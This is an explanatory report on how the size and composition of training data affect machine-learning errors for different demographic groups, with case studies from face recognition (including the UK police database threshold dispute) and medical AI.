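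Suppose 20% of a group breaks the benefit rules, and nothing else on file helps predict who does. An estimate of that rate from 950 people will usually fall between 17% and 23%, while an estimate from 50 people could easily fall anywhere from 9% to 31%. Rotterdam's model learned from 52 people under 27, so a different 52 might have led to quite different predictions for young people.

Letting a model tell groups apart can make this instability worse. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) found in preliminary tests that fitting a separate model to each group raised error rates for both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's records. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) found that errors on a scarce group can rise more steeply when the inputs include group membership. This problem does not appear in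 the example of the invented marker, because records from one group are no help in fitting a rule for the other. In most real tasks the groups have a good deal in common, and a developer has to weigh a rule that fits the small group badly against one that fits it erratically.

Equal numbers of training examples don't guarantee equal reliability either. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when two groups share one model, the same estimation error can reduce accuracy more for one group than the other because their inputs are distributed differently. Suppose the model gives income slightly too much weight. If incomes in one group are spread twice as widely around the same average, the mistake adds four times as much squared error for that group.

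### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues worked out how to separate these causes. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample, and taking the majority verdict on each person. They split a group's error into three parts:

group error = bias + variance + noise.

Here, unlike elsewhere in this report, *bias* has its statistical meaning, which is the error that arises when the majority verdict differs from the best possible prediction. *Variance* is the error that arises when individual models differ from the majority verdict. For yes/no predictions, variance counts as negative where the majority verdict is wrong, because a model that differs from it is then right. *Noise* is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because people with identical records have different outcomes. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their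 differences in bias, variance and noise.

More records of the same kind reduce variance, but reducing bias takes a more flexible model, and reducing noise takes new input variables. In the marker example, the 15% error in group B is entirely bias if the files record the group and the model ignores it. If nobody recorded the group, the error behaves like noise, and the only remedy is to start recording the group. Chen and colleagues assume that the labels are right, so their method does not detect label bias.

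In a test on American census records, a model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. Extrapolation suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. More data would barely narrow the gap in false positive rates, which were 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women.

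Part of the remaining gap was related to occupation. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded inputs explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories might help more than additional records.

A model doesn't always err more often on groups that are scarce in its data. The same researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, of whom 70.8% were White and 3.4% Hispanic. The model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients and much higher for Black patients, even though Black patients were more numerous and the two groups had similar death rates. On a third task, predicting book ratings from reviews, the model did worse on female authors, and the analysis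 suggested that extra reviews of their books could close the gap completely.

### How error falls as data grows

Rolf and colleagues express the effect of group size in a formula. If *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of training records from group *g* and *n* is the total, the group's error is approximately

*σ*<sub>g</sub>² / *n*<sub>g</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + *τ*<sub>g</sub>² / *n*<sup>*q*</sup> + *δ*<sub>g</sub>.

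The first term shrinks only with more records from the group itself, while the second, which covers what the groups have in common, shrinks with records from any group. The last term, *δ*<sub>g</sub>, is the error that remains however much data is added, and it comes from noise and the bias built into that type of model. The exponents *p* and *q* determine how fast the first two terms shrink. If *p* is 1, doubling a group's records halves the first term. For skin-lesion patients aged 55 and over, the researchers estimated *p* at 0.2, which means that halving the term would take 32 times as many records.

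If the groups differ only in size, the mix that minimizes the *overall* error gives a small group more than its share of the population, because an extra record from a group with few records reduces that error more than another from the majority. With *p* equal to 1, each group's best share is proportional to the square root of its population share, so a group that makes up 5% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data. The formula doesn't apply to the marker example, where B's share made no difference below one half, because it assumes that a group's error falls smoothly as its records accumulate, and a single cutoff breaks that assumption.

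Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on photographs, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes, changing the mix of two groups while keeping the size of the training data fixed. Overall error barely changed across a wide range of mixes, even where each group's error changed considerably. Reweighting helped most when one group was almost absent, but less than a better mix of data would have. It had little effect on the course and income data, and it made errors worse on the book reviews.

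The formula is less useful for choosing a mix of data. When the researchers used a pilot sample of 5,000 to estimate the best mix of genres for 40,000 book reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten attempts.

### Changing only the make-up of the data

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only a group's share of the training data. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained models to recognize 14 chest diseases in X-rays. They varied the proportion of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, kept the number of images and cases of each disease constant, and repeated the experiment 20 times. They measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen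 ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

Models trained on X-rays of one sex did worse on the other. Even when the scarcer sex made up 25% of the data, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. Models trained on equal numbers of each sex did about as well on each as models trained on that sex alone. The same pattern appeared in a second X-ray collection and with two other types of model.

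Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment with one image per patient, because a few patients had contributed as many as 184 images. The sex ratio of the training data still mattered for some diseases, but it did not explain every gap. For collapsed lungs, models did better on men in one collection whatever the training mix, and better on women in the other. Some models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men.

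One suspected cause was breast tissue, which *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes can also hide parts of the lung from human radiologists. But the gaps remained when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image. For collapsed lungs, they found large gaps only when they tested on images from one of the two collections, regardless of which one the model had trained on. This points to a problem with the test images or their labels, and the researchers suspected that the labels contained many errors. Collecting more X-rays of women for training would not correct such a problem.

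Two studies of other conditions also found gaps that balance did not remove. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports that a model did better on women. Its training data was balanced by sex, according to Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. Raumanns and colleagues trained models on images of skin lesions with seven different sex ratios and three age mixes. Their basic model did better on men when men dominated the data, and about equally well on both sexes when the data was balanced. But the models did best on younger patients under every age mix, including one with only about 120 training images of people aged 50 or under and about 820 of people over 80. The researchers ran no significance tests, so small differences in their results mean little, but the age pattern was consistent.

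A group's share of the training data affects accuracy for some groups and not others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on X-rays, skin images and online comments, varying a group's share of the data in 11 steps from 0% to 100%. Their X-ray model was as accurate on older patients when trained on none of them as when trained only on them, but a skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from a source missing from its data. The usual explanations (that a group was scarce in the earlier data, had a high error rate to begin with, or had unusual base rates) did not predict which groups would benefit from more data.

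The model tended to err more on groups it had seen little of when they lay further from the other groups in its *representation*, the internal numbers from which it computes its answer. In a toy case, a model that judges whether a handwritten digit is even can handle red digits after training only on green ones, since colour has nothing to do with the answer, but it does badly on high digits if it has trained only on low ones.

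Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on how much changing the mix can change a group's accuracy. If, among people with the same outcome, the probability of any pattern in the representation differs between the groups by at most *ε*, a group's accuracy can change by at most 2*ε* plus the change in overall accuracy. In the marker example *ε* is 0.3, which is far too large to rule out a 15-point loss for group B.

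Alloula and colleagues found that in two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle or type of X-ray raised average group accuracy by about 3 percentage points. They adapted models that had already trained on more than a million images, which may explain why their result differs from Larrazabal's. When they retrained whole models on their smaller datasets, the effects of the mix were up to ten times as large. An agency that trains a model from scratch on its own files therefore has more reason to worry about the mix than one that adapts a large existing model. The researchers warn against using their findings as an excuse not to collect data on marginalized groups.

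Mixing groups in the training data can worsen a model's performance when examples are scarce. Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, trained a chest X-ray model to detect enlarged hearts using patients under 60, patients of 60 and over, or both, with the same number of images each time. They measured average precision, which is higher when the model ranks true cases nearer the top. With 100 positive examples, the model trained on mixed data scored 0.538 on patients of all ages, compared with 0.596 when trained only on younger patients and about 0.643 when trained only on older ones. At 300 examples, mixed data gave better results than younger patients alone, and at 500 neither single-age set had a significant advantage over mixed data. The study doesn't explain the reversal, and its error margins don't account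 for random variation between training runs.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that balanced training data clearly improved software that detects fake videos of people talking. In *FairTalking-Bench*, their test of such software, they trained detectors on about 4,700 videos, either balanced by race, sex and age or skewed. Balance raised one detector's AUC only from 98.97% to 99.92%, but when the detector was set to flag just one real video in 1,000, it caught 90% of the fakes instead of 68%. Its measure of disparity in false positive rates fell from 49% to 27%, so considerable inequality remained even with perfectly balanced data.

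### What an average conceals

An AUC near 99% revealed little about those differences, and overall accuracy can be just as uninformative. Suppose a model correctly classifies 97% of the people in a group that makes up 95% of the population, and 60% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60%, or 95.15%. A buyer told that the model is "95% accurate" has no reason to suspect that it misclassifies two in five members of the smaller group.

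Overall accuracy can also rise when a change to the model hurts the smaller group. If a new version is correct for 98% of the larger group and 45% of the smaller one, overall accuracy rises to 95.35%, and a developer who compares versions by overall accuracy will pick the new one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that maximizes overall profit while refusing creditworthy minority applicants.

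Reporting accuracy for each group often gives an imprecise figure for the smaller group, because a group with too few people to learn from often has too few to test on. A random test sample of 1,000 people contains about 50 from the smaller group. If the model is right about 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 46% to 74%. For the larger group, the margin is about one point either way.

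A sample of 50 people is large enough to show that 60% accuracy is worse than 97%, but too small to detect smaller gaps reliably. If the model is right about 47 of the 50, its 6% error rate is double the larger group's 3%, yet the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 83% to 99%, which includes 97%. False negative rates are even harder to estimate because they depend only on the true cases. If the 50 people include ten true cases and the model misses four, its real false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

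Auditors often ignore this uncertainty and call a system unfair once the gap between groups passes a fixed limit. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, point out that such a rule treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. It raises false alarms about small groups and overlooks modest but well-established gaps in large ones. They calculated how extreme a small group's results must be to count as evidence of unequal selection rates. If a system refuses half the population, it must refuse at least nine members of a group of ten. If it refuses 90% of the population, even refusing everyone in a group counts as evidence only when the group has at least 35 members, because in a smaller group this could too easily happen by chance.

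When a group's sample is too small, a statistical test cannot detect a disadvantage however badly the system treats the group, so a finding of "no significant difference" is not evidence of fairness. The problem grows when auditors combine traits, because there are far fewer women over 60 with a migrant background than women overall.

Auditors can get around much of this by over-sampling small groups for the test, because measuring accuracy within a group doesn't require a sample that matches the population. Estimating an accuracy of 60% to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,000 people from the group. An auditor who sampled the whole population at random would need about 20,000 people to find that many, and would have to establish the true outcome for each one.

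## Documented cases in face recognition and medicine

Researchers running an experiment choose the training data, so they can test how changing it affects the results. But police forces and hospitals buy finished products, and the developers rarely disclose which faces or patients were in the training data. Testing such a product can show that it makes more errors on one group without showing why. The evidence on consequences is also uneven. A few studies trace wrong results to the people who received them, many more count errors on stored images, and some only count how many people from each group are in the data.

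### Gender Shades and the benchmarks before it

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) examined products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese brand, that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The researchers gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and graded each person's skin on a scale that dermatologists use. These were the error rates:

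| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The benchmark photo collections developers used would have hidden much of this. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one leading benchmark, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A. A product with Face++'s error rates would get about 96.7% of people right on a benchmark with IJB-A's mix, while misjudging a third of darker-skinned women.

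The skewed benchmarks help explain why the companies overlooked the errors, but not why their products made them. None of the three had published its training data. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test later in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Microsoft said it had broadened its training data, which fits the theory that the data caused the errors. But it had also improved the classifier at the same time, so the drop can't be credited to the data alone.

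### What NIST's tests find now

Face recognition is a different task from guessing someone's sex. The software converts each face into a list of numbers, scores how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and in a police search it can make the wrong person a suspect.

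In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the first large study of how face recognition errors vary between groups, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. Patrick Grother, who led the study, called this an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help, but stressed that the study had not investigated causes.

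Large gaps remain. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), presented in June 2026, gives results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, with the same threshold for everyone. The algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland, but about 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. Ratios can be larger when the groups also differ in sex and age. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists finding that the top-performing system of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

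Searches of a database are harder to interpret, because a person is more likely to be falsely matched when the database contains many similar-looking people. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes searches of a database of about 350,000 people. Its examples include false positive rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women as for Eastern European women. The database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women.

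If false positives rise in proportion to the number of women from the same region, the larger number of East Asian women explains a factor of 3.4, and a gap of about 60 times per comparison remains. The West African gap grows from 19 to about 50 times because those women had fewer chances of a false match. But NIST highlights a case in which no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so gaps this large are avoidable.

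Poor lighting can cause false negatives, especially if a camera underexposes dark skin. False positive rates differ between groups even with good photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names under-representation in the training data as one possible cause. The evidence from algorithms developed in Asia supports this explanation, but developers in different countries may also use different methods, and NIST tests the algorithms without seeing their training data. A racially balanced training set is not necessarily the best remedy. In experiments by Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues (2021), training only on African faces produced less bias than training on a balanced set.

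### The UK Police National Database

British police forces search the Police National Database with software from the German company Cognitec. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs. A trained operator checks the faces it returns, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 searches a month and must look for other evidence before acting on a match.

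The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the Home Office published in December 2025, tested this software on photographs of 401 volunteer actors, extras and police cadets. The Laboratory built a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs it had added to the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not in it.

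With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold always returns someone, even if the person is not in the database. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of searches for absent people that return at least one face above the threshold. It varied enormously with the setting and the group:

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, white | Asian | Black | Black women |
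|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. At 0.70, it was 4.4 times as high, but the gap had grown from about 5 percentage points to nearly 40. Lowering the threshold produces far more false positives for everyone and adds most of them to the groups that already had the most. Looking only at the ratios could give the false impression that it makes the system fairer.

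The exact ratio at 0.80 is unreliable because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error just as large, and a single false positive among the roughly 170 white volunteers would produce about that rate. It is much more certain that a gap exists, since the probability of it arising by chance is below 0.1%. The Laboratory judged the differences at 0.85 too small to be statistically significant, but with only 60 Black women among the volunteers, that doesn't establish that the software treats groups equally at 0.85.

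Raising the threshold also makes the software miss more true matches for some groups than for others. At 0.90, it produced no false positives, but it found only 87% of true matches for Black people (83% for Black men), compared with 91% for white people and 98% for Asian people.

### Who ends up on the list

When face recognition software returns a false positive, the risk falls on the person in the database who is wrongly matched, and rarely on the unknown person in the submitted picture. Most of the faces the software returns belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture.

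Which groups appear therefore depends partly on whom the police are looking for. The Laboratory estimated what would happen at a threshold of 0.70 if the people in the submitted pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people police arrest. Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked wrong matches, although they account for only 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. The corresponding figures for White men are 29% and 69%. These estimates assume the Laboratory's balanced database. If the real one contains proportionally fewer Black women, as arrest figures suggest, their share of the wrong matches would be lower.

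The real database, by contrast, makes false positives more likely because it has over 100 times as many photographs as the test database. Suppose every comparison with a stranger has the same small, independent chance of exceeding the threshold. If a search has a 9.9% chance of at least one false positive, searching a database with ten times as many photographs raises the chance to 1 − 0.901¹⁰, or about 65%. This formula exaggerates the increase if a few people have unusually common-looking faces, but it shows why police can't assume that the Laboratory's percentages apply to their own searches.

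### The argument over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in facial recognition technology in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for a possible match, which significantly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

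The drop doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost, because the count includes wrong matches. In the Laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the true match rate by only 1.6 percentage points. But its photographs were mostly clear, while even the right person can get a low score from a blurry CCTV picture. The forces' complaint was therefore plausible. To judge whether the lower setting's benefits outweighed its harms, they would have needed to count how many of the additional matches were correct, separately for each group.

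The Home Office and the police council refused to tell the reporters which threshold they use. According to the Home Office's summary, the system finds "over 99%" of true matches at the operational setting. In the Laboratory's results, that rate is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and higher only at lower thresholds. The police therefore probably use a threshold of around 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

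The Home Office says in its summary that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its search results "in a limited set of circumstances". It argues that officers' visual checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person, but the Laboratory did not test those checks. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knew how many people the police had questioned after a wrong match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee police forces, attributed the lack of known harm to luck rather than design, in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

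In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it had heard about the bias only the week before. It was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

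### The replacement and the events of 2026

The Laboratory tested a version of the software that Cognitec released in 2020 and has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office bought a new algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. This appears to be the software from the French company Idemia that the National Physical Laboratory tested in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The Home Office planned to begin operational testing in early 2026.

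It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches. The inspectors reported in November 2026, and CaraComp's article summarizes their findings. Police had run 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% had returned at least one possible match. The figure was 56% before the brief threshold change in 2024, although the two figures may not count the same searches. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks. Forces also did not always record their searches, which makes it hard to find out how many wrong matches led to an investigation.

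Live face recognition, which scans crowds as they pass a camera, has raised similar concerns. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its use after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO later audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. In November the government announced plans for a statutory framework and a new oversight body, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026).

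### Did the training data cause the police errors?

The public record on this case does not establish that unrepresentative training data caused the gap in false positives. The Laboratory's report measures errors and does not discuss what Cognitec trained the software on. Image quality could have contributed to the false positives, because most of the submitted pictures were selfies and other photographs taken in uncontrolled lighting. But they were generally clear and showed the whole face, and NIST finds gaps in false positives even with good photographs. Because the database was balanced, an excess of Black or Asian faces among the photographs searched cannot explain the gap. The most likely source is therefore the algorithm itself, whose behaviour depends on its training data, its design and how alike the faces in each group are.

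A shortage of Black faces in Cognitec's training data doesn't explain the results well on its own. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women but only 0.4% for Black men. The data might have lacked Black women in particular, but the rates also varied by age, from 5.2% for people in their twenties to 0.1% for people over 41. To settle the question, someone would have to retrain the same software on a different mix of faces, or at least obtain a breakdown of the original training data.

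### Wrong genetic results that reached patients

In one medical case, researchers could trace the error from the records to the patient. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is a thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death, and laboratories look for gene variants that cause it. A variant is more likely to be dangerous if it appears in patients but not in healthy people. If nearly all the healthy people in the comparison are white, a harmless variant that is common only among people of African ancestry will look rare and therefore suspicious.

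Arjun Manrai and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, found that laboratories had told several patients, all of African or unspecified ancestry, that they carried disease-causing variants. Later evidence showed that the variants were benign. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, cite the case as an example of what under-sampling can cause.

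If 3% of Black people and no white people carry a harmless variant, it will never appear in a comparison group of 200 white people. Adding 60 Black people gives an 84% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.97⁶⁰), and adding 100 gives a 95% chance. Manrai and colleagues ran simulations with the real variants and also found that including even small numbers of Black Americans would probably have prevented the mistakes.

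The link to unrepresentative data is stronger here than in any of the face recognition cases, because each step is visible. However, people drew the faulty rule from published studies, without a trained model. The researchers counted wrong reports but did not measure what treatment the patients went on to receive. A wrong report is itself a harm, since a positive result can lead to years of monitoring and to testing of relatives.

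Patients can also suffer harm when the data includes them. American laboratories long estimated kidney function with a formula that multiplied the result for Black patients by about 1.16. Its developers based the adjustment on a difference they had found in data that included Black participants. Patients begin to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20, so a Black patient whose unadjusted estimate was 18 received a score of 20.9 and did not yet qualify. The US transplant network ordered hospitals to correct this in 2023, and by March 2024 more than 14,300 Black patients had received credit for an average of two years of waiting time. A larger sample would not have prevented the delay, because it came from a decision to treat race as a biological adjustment. The replacement formula omits race, but it tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients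 and overestimate it in others.

The cost-based software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied affected real patients too, but through its label rather than through missing records.

### Errors measured on stored scans and photographs

Most medical studies test a model on stored images rather than in patient care, comparing its output with an expert's answer. In *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Esther Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022) used a model to outline the chambers and muscle of the heart in scans from 5,903 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They measured the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The overlap was about 94% for white people and 86% to 89% for minority groups.

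The training data was nearly balanced by sex but 81% white. The racial gap remained after the researchers accounted for other characteristics they had recorded. Members of the same team later showed that changing the racial mix of the training data changed the gap, so the link between the two is well supported. In another of their studies, models could tell Black and white volunteers apart mainly from tissue outside the heart, such as fat under the skin. Cropping the scans tightly around the heart reduced the gap without eliminating it, which suggests that differences in this tissue explain part of the gap.

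A poor outline matters because doctors use it to calculate how well the heart pumps. Mastrodicasa and van Assen (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for cardiac imaging is ready for widespread clinical use*, write that the difference in performance caused heart failure to be misclassified more often in minority groups. These errors occurred in a research dataset and did not affect anyone's treatment.

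Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested how well three models could separate malignant from benign skin conditions in 656 photographs with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.72 on the lightest skin and from 0.50 to 0.57 on the darkest; an AUC of 0.50 is no better than chance. Further training on these photographs closed the gap between light and dark skin, which is fairly direct evidence that the original training data was part of the problem. Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin when they judged from photographs alone. Developers often use such judgments as labels, so a model trained on many photographs of dark skin could still learn the wrong diagnoses.

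Even a fair model can widen disparities in diagnosis. In an experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues (2024), doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with help from a model that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. Its suggestions made the doctors more accurate overall, but among general practitioners they widened the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin by about 5 percentage points.

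Differences in how accurately AI models diagnose different groups from chest X-rays are well documented, but their cause is disputed. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained models on large public X-ray collections and measured how often they classified sick patients as healthy. This error was more common for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes, and more common still for some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Critics replied that software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and that errors in those labels, or differences in how common disease was in each group, could produce some of the pattern.

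Kulkarni and Visweswaran describe a study of 56 algorithms that detect abnormal heart rhythms in electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Accuracy for Black and Asian patients differed by 39%, although the algorithms' overall scores were similar. When the researchers retrained their own model with a penalty for unequal performance, the gap shrank considerably and overall performance fell modestly. The data had not changed, so at least part of the gap came from what the model was trained to optimize.

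### Pathology and general medical models since 2025

Newer models learn from far larger datasets, and many serve as a common base for dozens of tasks, but gaps between demographic groups remain. In *Contrastive Learning Enhances Fairness in Pathology Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), Shih-Yen Lin and colleagues examined models that diagnose 20 types of cancer from tissue images. They found significant differences in performance by race, sex or age in 29.3% of the diagnostic tasks.

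The researchers attribute part of the problem to limited diversity in the training data, but they also found that some mutations are more common in certain populations. A model that has learned to associate a cancer with the visible effects of one mutation will do worse in populations where that mutation is rare. A new training method that encourages the model to focus on differences between diseases and ignore differences between groups removed 88.5% of the disparities. The method needed no data from new patients, so the existing slides contained more useful information about the disadvantaged groups than the original models had extracted.

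Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2025) used five X-ray collections from different countries to test general models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports. The models missed disease more often in women and Black patients than in others, and most often in Black women. Radiologists' diagnoses showed smaller gaps, so the difficulty human experts have with the same images does not fully explain the models' gaps.

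Language models can give different medical advice for the same case because of how the patient is described. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, changing only the description of the patient, and collected 1.7 million answers. The models recommended advanced scans more often when the patient was described as rich. For some groups of gay and transgender patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. The study did not identify the training texts behind these differences, and it tested recommendations rather than the care of real patients.

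### A skewed dataset and no gap

An almost entirely white dataset can also produce a model that works about equally well for everyone. Peter Noseworthy and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, tested a model that detects a weak heart pump from an ECG. The patients in its training data were 96.2% non-Hispanic white. The researchers then tested it on 52,870 others:

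| Group | Patients with known group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 44,524 | 0.931 |
| Black | 651 | 0.937 |
| Asian | 557 | 0.961 |
| Hispanic | 331 | 0.937 |
| Native American | 223 | 0.938 |

The researchers also trained a version on white patients alone, and its AUC was at least 0.930 in every group. A different model could partly infer patients' race from their ECGs, so the recordings differed across groups, but the differences had little bearing on this diagnosis.

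The smaller groups contained few people whose hearts pumped weakly, so the test could have missed a moderate gap. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients, so error rates might still differ between groups if a clinic applies one threshold to everyone. Even so, the result shows that a dataset's make-up is not a reliable guide to how well a model will perform.

### Clinical instruments with unmeasured errors

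*Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 690 scores and checklists on MDCalc, a website that doctors use to estimate risks and choose treatments. Participants in the studies behind these instruments were 73% white and 55% male. Compared with the US population, white people were over-represented and Latino people under-represented. Among the 374 instruments with a usable breakdown by sex, 65% had more male participants than female. These figures don't measure how accurate the instruments are for each group.

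The review did not test whether any instrument makes more errors on the groups its developers under-sampled. Obra and colleagues call such imbalances "potential" bias and reserve "observed bias" for documented differences in performance. Some imbalances are appropriate, since a score for a testicular condition needs no women. It is harder to justify studying only men for a depression scale, as the developers of one widely used scale did.

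The samples are also small. The median instrument is based on 853 participants, so a group that makes up 5% of them has about 43 people, too few to reveal a modest gap in accuracy.

The way developers establish outcomes can also exclude people. About a quarter of the instruments (177) depend on following patients after their first visit, and 70 of these require phone calls or appointments for at least some of the follow-up. The study behind the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a brain scan after an injury, left out patients who could not be reached. Exclusions like this are more likely to affect people without a stable phone number or transport, and a table of participants by race and sex would not show that they are missing.

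## What opacity is, and whom it keeps in the dark

Outsiders often can't tell why a face recognition or medical product makes more errors on one group, because its maker has not published the training data. This is one kind of *opacity*, a person's inability to learn how a system reaches its outputs. Opacity has several causes, and the people who run a system may understand it even when the people it scores can't, so whether opacity hides bias depends on what is hidden and from whom.

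### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret. A person may have the code but lack the training to read it. Or the system may be so complex that even experts with full access cannot follow how it arrives at a result. Burrell attributes this third form to a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which adjusts many numbers at once, and the way people reason.

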